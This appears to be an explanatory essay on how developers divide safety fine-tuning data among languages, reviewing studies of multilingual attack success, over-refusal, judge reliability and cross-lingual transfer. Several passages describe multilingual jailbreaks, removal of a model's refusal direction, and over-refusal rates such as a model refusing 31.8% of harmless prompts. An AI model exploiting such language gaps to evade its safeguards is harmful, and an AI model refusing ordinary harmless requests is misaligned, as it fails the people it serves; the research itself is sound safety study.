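# Dividing Safety Fine-Tuning Data Among Languages So That the Worst-Served Stay Aligned

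## What is being divided among the languages?

Safety fine-tuning teaches a language model that can already produce fluent text to refuse dangerous requests, be honest and avoid harm. Developers do most of it in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that researchers designed most safety methods for English, around large annotated datasets that most languages lack. Developers then release the finished models to nearly everyone. The world has more than 7,000 living languages, according to the Ethnologue catalogue that Our World in Data draws on, and people may write to a popular chatbot in hundreds of them.

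A developer who wants to protect more than just English speakers has to decide how to divide safety examples among languages. Making and checking each example costs money, so the total number of examples, called the budget, is limited. The fraction of the budget that goes to one language is the language share. Because the budget is fixed, every extra example in Spanish means one fewer in Swahili or English.

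### How a model gets its safety behaviour

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. Nothing in that objective favours refusing, and web text includes instructions for doing harm, so a model that has only been pretrained will often continue a dangerous request by answering it.

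Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects prompts with good example answers and trains the model to imitate those answers by raising the probability of each answer token given the prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers. Each item has a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one, and training minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

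Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning reaches a similar result in more steps. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The language model then generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, chose DPO for their experiments partly because it needs no reward model. Avoiding a reward model matters more with many languages than with one, because a reward model that handles Latvian poorly will also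 score Latvian answers poorly.

*WildTrace* (2026) lists 2.15 million SFT examples, 260,000 DPO pairs and 170,000 reinforcement learning samples for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Safety data is a small part of this. The recipe table in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has three safety datasets with a total of 110,295 SFT examples, about 5% of the SFT stage, and 26,671 DPO pairs.

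That 5% seems to have a large effect. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the model after each stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate fell to 3.0% after SFT, rose after DPO, and fell partway back to 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement had occurred by the end of SFT, but the stages differ in their data as well as their method, so we can't conclude from these results that SFT is the better technique.

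### What one example contains

The three invented items below each have a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, which is the form DPO uses. For SFT, the developer would keep only the prompt and the chosen answer.

| Behaviour | Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | How do I get into my neighbour's flat without a key while she's away? | I can't help with entering someone else's home. If you think something is wrong, call her, the landlord or the police. | A list of ways to force the lock |
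| Honesty | In what year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity? | He didn't. His 1921 prize was mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. | 1921 |
| Harmlessness | Write a joke about my colleague's stammer for his leaving party. | A few jokes about the colleague's departure that leave the stammer alone | A joke that mocks the stammer |

A training set made only of refusals risks teaching a model to refuse everything, so developers mix in ordinary requests. The default SFT set in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) has 10,000 items, half safety prompts and half general ones. A model wrote the answers under instructions to refuse unsafe requests clearly and point to a legitimate alternative, and to answer the general ones helpfully.

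In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) went further and paired harmful prompts with harmless ones. They removed the dangerous phrase from a prompt, translated the resulting template, and filled the gap once with something harmful and once with something harmless. For example, "Where can I buy ___ without a prescription?" is a dangerous question about a strong opioid but a harmless one about reading glasses. Because the rest of the wording is identical, a model can't get both right by reacting to the phrasing.

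### Two ways to be wrong

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers unsafely, so lower is better. If a tester sends 200 harmful requests in Swahili and the model answers 24 of them unsafely, the attack success rate in Swahili is 24/200, or 12%.

Over-refusal is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. If the same tester sends 150 harmless questions in Swahili and the model refuses 12, over-refusal is 12/150, or 8%.

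Any claim that a split works for a language needs both numbers, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Neuwinger and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on translated requests across 60 languages and got an attack success rate of 0.4%, but the model also refused 31.8% of the harmless twins, which leaves speakers of those languages with a safe model that is often useless.

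### Text is not spread the way speakers are

A high-resource language has a lot of text and annotation available for training, and a low-resource language has little. English has far more than any other language. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest public collections of web text, which has 16 trillion tokens of English and 13 trillion for almost 200 other languages combined. English was also the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while Spanish, the second most common, had 6.0% (W3Techs, *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, 2026).

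Among languages other than English, the amount of text has surprisingly little to do with the number of speakers. The next table compares word counts from *FineWeb2* (2025), another large web collection, with approximate numbers of speakers. The last column gives the number of words per speaker.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Words in *FineWeb2* (billions) | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
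| Danish | 5.5 | 28.1 | 5,100 |
| German | 133 | 262.3 | 1,970 |
| Bengali | 274 | 6.2 | 22 |
| Hindi | 611 | 11.2 | 18 |
| Swahili | 95 | 0.57 | 6 |
| Amharic | 78 | 0.24 | 3 |

(The Danish figure covers native speakers in Europe; the others include second-language speakers.) Amharic has about fourteen times as many speakers as Danish but less than a hundredth of the text. A "proportional" split could therefore mean one based on available text or one based on speakers, and the two would give very different language shares.

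The available text can also be narrow in subject. Oepen and colleagues found that in up to 25 of their language datasets, especially those for African languages, more than half of the documents came from biblical websites. A model can learn grammar from scripture, but scripture contains little about bank fraud or medicine doses.

A language can be called "low-resource" because it lacks text or because it lacks annotation, meaning labels and judgements that people have added. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, argue that Persian has plenty of text but too little annotation. Persian accounted for 0.70% of the pages in a July 2026 web crawl, slightly more than Arabic and enough to put it in the top twenty languages. It lacks good labelled data for particular purposes, and one of the gaps they name is preference data, which DPO trains on. This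 matters for the budget because more safety examples can directly fix a shortage of annotation but probably can't do much for a model that barely understands the language.

Which languages count as "low-resource" also depends on the study. Krasnodębska and colleagues count Polish as low-resource within a set of 12 European languages, yet Polish has 73 billion words in *FineWeb2*, about 300 times as many as Amharic. A good result for "low-resource languages" in a European study is therefore weak evidence about Amharic.

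### What the budget pays for

Someone has to write the prompts and answers, or have a model write them. Someone has to translate them, and a person who knows the language should check the translation. Training also takes computing time.

People are the expensive part. Neuwinger and colleagues describe the recruitment of native speakers for this kind of sensitive work as costly and slow. The cheap substitutes have their own troubles: machine translation carries over English names and situations instead of local ones, and a well-aligned model asked to translate a harmful prompt will often refuse. (Their gap-filling templates are partly a way around this, since a template with the dangerous phrase removed is harmless.)

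Two datasets show how the costs can fall. XSafety contains 2,800 queries in each of 10 languages, 28,000 items in all. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the queries were machine-translated and then professionally proofread in two rounds. The proofreading makes the labour cost grow with every language. Krasnodębska and colleagues automated more of the work. They translated only the seed material, had a model generate more than 100,000 candidate prompts per language, and used automatic safety classifiers to filter prompts and answers down to a little over 4,000 usable pairs per language. People audited 1,200 samples across all the languages and found every preferred answer to be a valid refusal. This method is much cheaper per item, but it depends on having a generator and classifiers that work in the language, which they had for Latvian and might not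 have for Tigrinya.

Prices differ between languages, so the meaning of an "equal split" depends on whether the budget is a number of examples or a sum of money. Suppose, with made-up prices, that a checked example costs $2 in German and $6 in Amharic. Equal numbers of examples would put three quarters of the money into Amharic, while equal money would give Amharic one quarter of the examples.

Computing time also limits the search for a good split. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning runs were too long and expensive to test the full range of datasets and methods. One run on the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days before the developers improved their software. They were mixing only a handful of subjects, such as mathematics and code, and testing shares for 200 languages by brute force would take far more computing time.

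It also matters whether the total is fixed. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested this for pretraining, with 30 languages and models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. When they held the total at 100 billion tokens and raised the English share, the model's predictions in the other languages stayed about as good until English reached roughly 40%, then got worse. When they held the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, predictions in the other languages barely got worse, even with English at 60% of the mix. The damage came from taking data away from the other languages, not from adding English. These experiments measured language skill, and safety may behave differently, but they suggest that some data in a fixed budget can be moved to one language with little harm to the others.

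### Why an equal split runs thin

Giving every language the same number of examples is the obvious fair division, and it works when there are few languages. The balanced training set of Krasnodębska and colleagues has 34,668 examples, 2,889 in each of 12 languages. Divided equally among 200 languages, the same total would give each about 173.

Each language's examples also have to cover different dangers. The same dataset uses 14 categories of crime and 10 styles of attack, which makes 140 combinations. A language with 2,889 examples has about 20 for each combination, but a language with 173 has barely more than one. Splitting the budget equally among all 7,000 living languages would give each fewer than five examples. No one has shown that 173 examples are too few, and they may be plenty if the languages reinforce each other. But an equal split over many languages relies on that reinforcement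 happening.

There are two main objectives for choosing the split. The average-case objective is to minimise risk averaged over languages or users. The worst-group objective is to minimise risk in the worst-served language, meaning the one where the model does worst on a stated safety measure.

The gap between these two depends largely on cross-lingual transfer, where training in one language changes behaviour in another. If transfer were perfect, an English example would protect an Amharic speaker as well as an Amharic example would, and the developer could buy whichever examples were cheapest. If there were no transfer, the model would stay as unsafe as it was after pretraining in every language without its own examples, and the developer would face a stark choice between average users and the worst-served language.

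The evidence suggests that safety training partly transfers between languages, though people read it differently. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) warn that safety fixes made in English may work as "English-only upgrades". They base this partly on experiments in which researchers edited facts in a model in English and often found the edit missing in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. Editing a fact is a much narrower change than safety fine-tuning, so this result is at most suggestive. Neuwinger and colleagues trained on many languages at once and found that safety improved nearly as much in languages absent from the safety training data as in those included. The two findings are compatible, since a broad mix of languages may transfer where English alone does not. If so, developers need to find out which languages to include, and how many, for the rest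 to improve with little extra training.

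## Which languages are worst served, and how surely can that be measured?

The first studies found that the languages with the least text are the worst served. In 2023 Yong and colleagues translated harmful English prompts and sent them to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the success rate was 79% for attacks through low-resource languages and less than 15% for high-resource ones.

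Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 315 harmful prompts that native speakers had translated into nine languages. They added no jailbreak instructions to the prompts. In English, both models gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time. GPT-4's rate averaged 3.6% across Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and 10.2% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. ChatGPT did worse, with a rate of 28.3% in Bengali. An attacker who could pick whichever language worked got an unsafe answer from GPT-4 on 27.3% of the prompts, so people can exploit weak safety training in a language they don't speak.

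Neuwinger and colleagues ran the same 315 prompts on newer, smaller models. They used a different judge to mark the answers, so their rates can't be compared with the 2023 ones, but languages can still be compared within each model. Qwen3.5-9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed the old pattern in a much weaker form, with an attack success rate of 0% in English and the high-resource languages and 2.2% in the low-resource ones. In Olmo-3-7B, the gap was between English, at 0.6%, and both other groups, at 6.8% for the high-resource languages and 6.0% for the low-resource ones.

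### Released models in 2026

The main test by Neuwinger and colleagues is much broader. It starts from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, an English collection of undisguised requests. The researchers turned each request into three templates with different wordings and filled the gaps in each template in about five ways, which gave roughly 2,900 prompts for each of 60 languages. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, judged the answers.

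Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers to the 200 original English requests, but its attack success rate on the translated prompts was 13.7%. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did better in translation, with a rate of 5.3% compared with 13.0% on the English originals. Qwen3.5-27B stayed under 1% in both. A developer who tested only in English would have ranked Llama last and Olmo level with the safest models in the group, greatly overestimating Olmo's safety on translated prompts.

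Each model's attack success rate varies widely by language, which the averages don't show. The table gives the rates in percent for a few of the languages. The English row uses the expanded English prompts to match the other rows, so Llama's rate there is 8.0% rather than 13.0%. Gemma is Google's open model family, and Apertus is a Swiss one.

| Language | Olmo-3.1-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-4-31B | Apertus-v1.5-8B |
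|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| French | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Amharic | 7.8 | 9.6 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Basque | 18.2 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 4.3 |
| Greek | 24.4 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Bengali | 25.1 | 14.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Albanian | 25.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Yoruba | 16.8 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 15.5 |

Llama is "worst in English" only compared with the average of the other languages. Its English rate is 8.0% on the expanded prompts and 13.0% on the originals. Fifteen languages have rates above 8.0%, and four of them (Yoruba, Nepali, Japanese and Bengali) also exceed 13.0%. At the low end, Llama's rate in Dutch is 0.4%.

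No language is worst for every model. Gemma does worst in Basque, Llama and Apertus-v1.5-8B in Yoruba, and Apertus-70B in Hungarian, at 24.0%. Looking only for languages with little text would miss some weak ones, such as Hungarian and Japanese, which have plenty. Olmo's rate is lower in Amharic (7.8%) than in Danish (11.4%), even though Amharic has far less text. Either safety depends much less on the amount of text than the 2023 results suggested, or the Amharic figure is wrong, which there is some reason to suspect.

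The test covers only openly downloadable models, so its figures can't be carried over to the closed systems behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. About two thirds of its 60 languages are European, so an average over them mostly reflects results for European languages. Only five are from sub-Saharan Africa, and Tamil, Javanese and Igbo are missing.

### The ranking depends on the requests

Neuwinger and colleagues repeated the test with the same models and judge but a new set of 500 English requests, translated into 43 other languages. Nearly all of the requests came from jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request with role-play or another cover story to get past a model's refusals.

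Some of the rankings held. Apertus-v1.5-8B was again worst in Yoruba, though at 9.6% instead of 15.5%. Others didn't. Llama's worst language was now Japanese (14.1%), and Yoruba fell to 9.9%. Apertus-70B was worst in Bulgarian, with Hungarian close behind. Gemma had its highest rate in Chinese, at 6.8%. (Basque wasn't among the 44 languages.)

Local content can also change the ranking. The researchers wrote another set of prompts naming real groups, institutions and events from each language's local setting. For most models, these prompts succeeded slightly less often than the plain translations. But for Apertus-v1.5-8B, the success rate rose from 11.1% with translated prompts to 38.6% with local ones in Hausa, and from 3.7% to 17.2% in Amharic, which made Hausa its worst language by a wide margin. The local sets have only around 170 prompts per language, so I expect the jump to shrink somewhat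 with more data, but translated tests can still miss a large weakness.

### Broken answers can look safe

A model with very little ability in a language often fails to answer prompts in it. It may repeat one phrase until it reaches its length limit, echo the prompt or return nothing. These responses wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, so a judge who checks only for harm will mark them safe.

Deng and colleagues noticed this in 2023 and gave incoherent answers a separate label, "invalid". But they calculated the unsafe rate as a share of all answers, so every invalid answer still lowered the rate. The alternative is to calculate the rate among valid answers only.

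Whether broken answers are counted can change which language looks worst. Neuwinger and colleagues tested Apertus-8B twice on the translated HarmBench prompts. In the first run, they scored every answer, and the rates of harmful answers were highest in Swahili and Armenian, both near 18%. Amharic looked like one of the safest languages, at 4.9%. In the later run, they left out broken answers. The rates for most European languages changed by less than two percentage points, but Amharic's rose to 31.8% and Yoruba's rose from 9.6% to 26.7%.

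The change in scoring is probably the main cause, although the researchers don't say so. If it explains the whole jump in Amharic, then only about 15% of the answers were coherent (4.9 divided by 31.8), and nearly a third of those were unsafe. Results on their other test set partly support this, since Apertus-70B fell into loops on most of the Amharic prompts there. However, with broken answers removed, Apertus-8B's unsafe rate in Amharic on that set was only 7.8%, so the 31.8% figure is also uncertain.

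The share of all answers that are unsafe measures the danger in a single request today. The share of coherent answers that are unsafe is a better guide to what will happen when the model's Amharic improves, because the model already behaves unsafely and lacks only fluency. The second figure seems more useful for dividing a safety budget, but it should come with the share of answers that were broken, since a speaker who gets gibberish 85% of the time is badly served whatever the attack success rate.

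### Judges and translations are weakest where they matter most

Researchers use models as judges when there are thousands of answers in dozens of languages. Deng and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, by translating answers into English, having both people and GPT-4 label them, and measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The kappa was 0.86, which gave them good reason to trust GPT-4's labels, but the check covered only 15 prompts in each of 30 languages.

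Newer evidence is less reassuring, because judges agreed less in low-resource languages than in English. Neuwinger and colleagues had other judges re-score a sample of their models' answers. On harmful prompts, the main judge and Meta's Llama Guard had a kappa of 0.53 in English and 0.31 in low-resource languages. With Llama-3.3-70B as the second judge, the figures were 0.59 and 0.42. Most of the disagreement arose because the main judge was stricter and flagged partly helpful or dual-use answers that the others did not.

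A judge that is equally strict in every language would raise all the measured rates of unsafe answers but leave the ranking roughly intact. The ranking can mislead when the judge's accuracy varies by language. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10% of answers are unsafe in both English and Amharic, and that the judge catches 95% of the unsafe answers in English but only 60% in Amharic. The measured rates are then 9.5% and 6%, so Amharic looks safer, and a developer relying on them would move safety data away from Amharic.

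The gap between English and other languages mostly remains when a different judge is used. Among the untuned models in the sample, three comparisons showed a clear gap under the main judge. The gap also appeared in all three under Llama-3.3-70B and in two under Llama Guard, whose results for the third were too noisy to settle it. Nobody has tested whether the ranking of individual languages also stays the same across judges. That test would need many more answers per language.

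Clumsy translations of the prompts can also distort the measured rate, raising it if the model misses the danger in a request and lowering it if the model misses the request itself. Fifteen safety experts who were native or fluent speakers checked a sample of the prompts from Neuwinger and colleagues and rated their naturalness at 4.43 out of 5 on average. However, they covered only 11 languages, all European except Chinese. Greek scored lowest, at 3.38, and is also one of the languages where Olmo appears weakest. Nobody checked the Yoruba, Amharic or Bengali prompts in this way.

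Older test sets also rarely include the languages with the least digital text. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 papers published up to June 2025 and found that many relied entirely on machine translation. Almost 90% of the datasets included at least one language from the best-resourced class, but only 7.7% included any from the class with virtually no digital text, so the worst-served language is quite likely one that nobody has tested.

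A small study of a closed model shows how these problems can combine. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, by now an older model, in English and four West African languages. It refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. However, the scoring software recognised refusals mainly by English phrases such as "I cannot", so a refusal written in Yoruba could count as compliance. The English requests were also blunt, while the others were framed in stories about kings, folklore or traditional medicine, which may account for some of the drop.

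The study also used only 14 prompts per language. The results for Yoruba and Igala differ by about three prompts, and 5 refusals out of 14 is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 16% to 61%. The study gives fair reason to worry about all four languages, but it doesn't justify prioritizing Igala over Hausa in a budget.

### Some language always comes last by chance

Small tests cause a particular problem for anyone who looks for the worst language, because the search itself picks out bad luck. Suppose that 60 languages all have a true attack success rate of exactly 5%, and that a developer tests each with 200 independent requests. The expected number of unsafe answers is 10 per language. The standard deviation of the measured rate, meaning its typical distance from the true one, is

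√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

A single language will usually land between 2% and 8%. But the developer looks at the highest of 60 results. The chance that a given language reaches 18 or more unsafe answers is about 1.2%, and the chance that at least one of the 60 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.012)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.52

The worst measured rate will typically be about 18 out of 200, or 9%, and the best about 2%. One language will appear to have more than four times the risk of another, although all 60 have the same true risk. A worst-group objective would then send extra examples to a language that doesn't need them.

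Testing again with new requests exposes the mistake. The language that came last has no special weakness, so its expected rate in the second test is 5%, and the chance that it comes last again is about one in 60. The developer should estimate the rate from the new requests alone, because pooling both rounds would give about 28 unsafe answers out of 400, or 7%, which is still inflated by the bad luck that put this language last.

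A larger test also helps. With 2,000 requests per language, the worst measured rate among the 60 would be about 6%. That takes 120,000 requests, more than three times the 34,668 examples in the twelve-language training set described earlier, so the test could easily cost more than the training data. A cheaper plan is to test every language with 200 requests and then test the ten worst with 2,000 new ones each, for a total of 32,000.

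Developers can also correct the estimates without further testing, by shrinking each one towards the average:

estimate = average + w × (measured rate − average)

w = true variance / (true variance + chance variance)

Here the chance variance is the square of the 1.5 points above, and the true variance measures how much the languages really differ. A developer can estimate the true variance by subtracting the chance variance from the variance of the measured rates. In the example nothing is left, so w is 0 and every language gets an estimate of 5%. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 1 point, w would be about 0.3 and a measured 9% would shrink to 6.2%. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the same 9% would shrink only to 8.2%.

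Shrinking the estimates can work against the worst-group objective, because it pulls a language that really is much worse than the rest towards the average, along with those that scored badly by chance. The pull is strongest for languages with the fewest test items, which are often the low-resource ones. Shrinking works best for deciding which languages to test again.

The 60-language results use roughly 2,900 prompts per language, but these come from only 200 requests, and variants of one request tend to succeed or fail together. Neuwinger and colleagues account for this by resampling whole requests when they calculate their uncertainty. For Llama-3.1-8B in English, they get a rate of 9.9% with a 95% interval from 7.3% to 12.7%, about as wide as 470 independent prompts would give. The test is therefore more precise than one with 200 independent prompts per language, but much less precise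 than one with 2,900.

With a rough effective sample size of 500, chance alone would give Olmo's rates a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, but the actual figure is more than 6. The shrinkage weight w is therefore about 0.94, and shrinking moves Albanian only from 25.8% to about 25%. Olmo really is much less safe in Albanian than in French. But the order of Albanian, Bengali, Greek and Urdu means very little, because their rates are all within two points of one another. Judge error and clumsy translation add further uncertainty that more prompts would not reduce.

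Directing a budget at a group of poorly served languages therefore makes more sense than directing it at whichever one ranks last. That group is easy to find for Olmo. For Qwen3.5-27B, whose rate is below 1% in every language except Zulu (1.2%), there may be no group worth looking for with this kind of test.

### Later training can change which language is worst

Even a perfect ranking describes only one version of a model. Companies often fine-tune a released model for their own purposes, such as answering customers in Portuguese. Earlier research in English found that this fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the new data are harmless.

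Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the language of fine-tuning data affects a model's safety. They generated 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers in English, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on one language at a time using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They tested each fine-tuned model with 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of its fine-tuning data.

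The effects varied a great deal by model and language. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed in English after fine-tuning on the English data, but after fine-tuning on the same material in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance with harmful requests in English generally fell when the new data were in another language. Llama-3.2-3B became less safe in English whatever language it was trained on, but became less safe in the training language itself for only about half of the languages. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, mostly became less compliant. It also answered fewer harmless requests, so the training may have damaged it.

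In about two thirds of cases across the models, compliance rose more in the new language than English fine-tuning made it rise in English. General ability was a poor indicator of lost safety, since scores on a short knowledge test sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the models became less safe. A gentler setting of the training method still produced changes.

Hawkins and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model only in English and in its new language, so they didn't measure whether the worst-served language changed. It probably does in some cases. Suppose a model has an attack success rate of 4% in Portuguese and 10% in Swahili. If fine-tuning quadruples the Portuguese rate to 16% and leaves the Swahili rate unchanged, Portuguese becomes the worst-served language. The models in the study were small and the training was fairly aggressive, so a rise that large may be rare in bigger models.

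The developer who divided the original budget can't prevent this and might never learn of it. Whoever does the last round of training is best placed to test again, in the language of the new data as well as in English.

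## How far does safety training in one language carry over to others?

Safety training often carries over well to other languages, but this depends on the model and the language. A few thousand English examples can make a model much safer in Portuguese or Polish. The same examples can leave a larger model's safety weak in Slovenian, and at least one model's safety stayed weak in Zulu and Hausa after safety training in 44 other languages.

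The ideal experiment for deciding how to divide a safety-training budget would be to train copies of one model on the same number of safety examples, split differently among languages for each copy, and test every copy in many languages. Nobody seems to have run it. Researchers have varied the training languages, but in most cases they also changed the number of examples.

### Twelve European languages in four mixes

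Krasnodębska and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the twelve-language dataset described earlier. To watch models learn to refuse from a low starting point, they began with versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals had already been removed. The removal method computes the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Researchers call this difference the refusal direction because it separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers. Deleting it leaves a model that still writes fluently but answers most harmful requests.

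The researchers then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model (8B) and a 70-billion-parameter model (70B) on four mixes, each with 2,889 examples per language. They tested the models on 1,400 new harmful requests per language, covering the same 14 categories of crime as the training data. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Training mix | Examples | 8B average | 8B worst language | 70B average | 70B worst language |
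|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.4 | Polish, 79.0 | 67.9 | Polish, 88.9 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52 | Latvian, 6.2 | 5.12 | Slovenian, 19.8 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20 | Lithuanian, 5.7 | 2.89 | Slovenian, 11.1 |
| Eleven languages without English | 31,779 | 2.13 | Latvian, 5.3 | 2.01 | Polish, 8.3 |
| All twelve, balanced | 34,668 | 3.52 | Slovak, 9.2 | 0.47 | Slovenian, 1.5 |

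For the 70B model, English-only training worked almost perfectly in English, with a rate of 0.05%, and well in the other high-resource languages, but the rates were still 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Balanced training reduced the Slovenian rate to 1.47%. It also did slightly better than the six-language mix in the high-resource languages, so adding examples in the other six languages did no visible harm there.

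The 8B results look quite different. The paper's text calls the balanced mix the best for both models, but in its results table that mix has the highest, and therefore worst, average of the four for the 8B model. A mislabelled column could explain this, but two other results suggest the table is right. The English-only column exactly matches the English row in a separate table of single-language runs. The balanced 8B model also did worst of the four on RTP-LX, a separate test of toxic text, while the English-only one did best.

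The 8B ranking may still be unreliable. The paper gives the Polish rate of Meta's original 8B model as 2.25% in one table and 13.21% in another. The four averages are also within 1.4 points of each other and come from a single run per mix, so a second run might order them differently. It seems safest to conclude that the choice of mix made little difference to the 8B model's average.

English-only training may have worked so well for the 8B model partly because the model often stopped answering in the user's language. After that training, only 23% of its answers to Slovak requests were in Slovak, and 44% of those to Slovenian requests were in Slovenian. For the 70B model, both figures were above 99%. If the 8B model mostly switched to English, it could reuse the refusals it had just learned in that language. That would stop an attacker, but someone who reads only Slovak couldn't read the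 model's English answers. Switching can't be the whole explanation, because the balanced 8B model also switched (only 22% of its answers to French requests were in French) and was no safer for it.

### More languages also meant more examples

The balanced mix had twelve times as many examples as the English-only mix. Each model trained on its dataset three times over, so the balanced models also got about twelve times as much training. The improvement in the 70B model from 5.12% to 0.47% could come from the extra languages, the extra examples or both.

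A fair test would divide 2,889 examples among the twelve languages, about 240 each. If the 70B model then scored near 0.5%, the gain would be due to the variety of languages, whereas a score near 5% would mean it was due to the amount of data.

The two largest mixes are the closest in total size. Adding English to the other eleven languages increased the data by only 9%, yet the 70B average fell from 2.01% to 0.47%. However, the biggest improvement was in Polish, from 8.25% to 0.55%, and both mixes included 2,889 Polish examples. There is no obvious reason for English examples to help Polish more than any other language. The Polish drop may partly reflect random variation between training runs, in which case differences of several points in a single language are weak evidence.

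Another problem is that the starting models had already learned to refuse before their refusals were removed, and deleting one direction may leave much of that learning in place. Relearning could then need less data, and spread more easily between languages, than learning for the first time. English-only training did more than restore the old refusals, since it left the 8B model at 6.2% in Latvian, compared with 34.6% for Meta's original release. But the training and test requests came from the same generation process, so some of this gain may come from recognising their style.

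### One language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately, always with 2,889 examples. These runs hold the budget fixed but cover only the extreme splits, in which one language gets all the data. The table shows eight of the twelve runs, with averages calculated from the published rates.

| Training language | Rate in that language (%) | Average over all twelve (%) | Worst language (%) |
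|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 2.5 | Latvian, 6.2 |
| French | 1.1 | 3.5 | Italian, 13.4 |
| German | 1.2 | 5.8 | Latvian, 16.3 |
| Polish | 3.4 | 8.1 | Latvian, 19.6 |
| Spanish | 0.8 | 8.3 | Latvian, 23.8 |
| Slovenian | 1.6 | 10.8 | Latvian, 18.9 |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 15.1 | English, 26.6 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 20.8 | English, 35.0 |

Safety training in every language carried over to others to some extent. Even training in Latvian, the weakest source, cut the average from 59.4% to 20.8%. But transfer was much stronger in some directions than in others. English training left Latvian at 6.2%, while Latvian training left English at 35.0%.

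More surprisingly, English examples protected seven of the eleven other languages better than those languages' own examples did, including Latvian (6.2% against 8.1%) and Portuguese (0.4% against 4.9%). French, German, Czech and Slovenian did better with their own data. English gave both the lowest average rate and the lowest worst-language rate, so it is the best choice under either objective for a developer training this model on 2,889 examples in a single language.

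I don't expect that advice to hold for every model. The researchers ran the full set of single-language tests only on the 8B model, and English-only training left the 70B model at 19.8% in Slovenian. Data quality also varied by language. When a reviewer checked 100 examples per language, 96 of the "rejected" answers in Polish were dangerous, but only 63 in French, 63 in Latvian and 57 in German. French still transferred well, so data quality can't explain the whole pattern, but the runs differ in dataset as well as language.

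### Languages absent from the training data

A developer serving 200 languages will probably do safety training in only some of them. Testing that choice requires held-out languages, which appear in the test but not in the safety training data.

Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on 44 languages and tested them on 60, including 16 held out of training. They started with released models with their refusal behavior intact. They first used SFT, with about a quarter of the training signal coming from safety data and the rest from general instructions. They then used DPO on pairs of answers, most of which the model itself had written. The training and test requests came from different collections, so the models had to handle new requests as well as new languages. The averages below are attack success rates in percent and leave out English.

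| Model | Trained languages, before | After | Held-out languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

On average, a held-out language ended up at most 1.2 points worse than a trained one. This is strong evidence that safety training in a broad mix of languages carries over to languages outside the mix. The researchers didn't train a matching model on English alone, so the result doesn't show that 44 languages were necessary.

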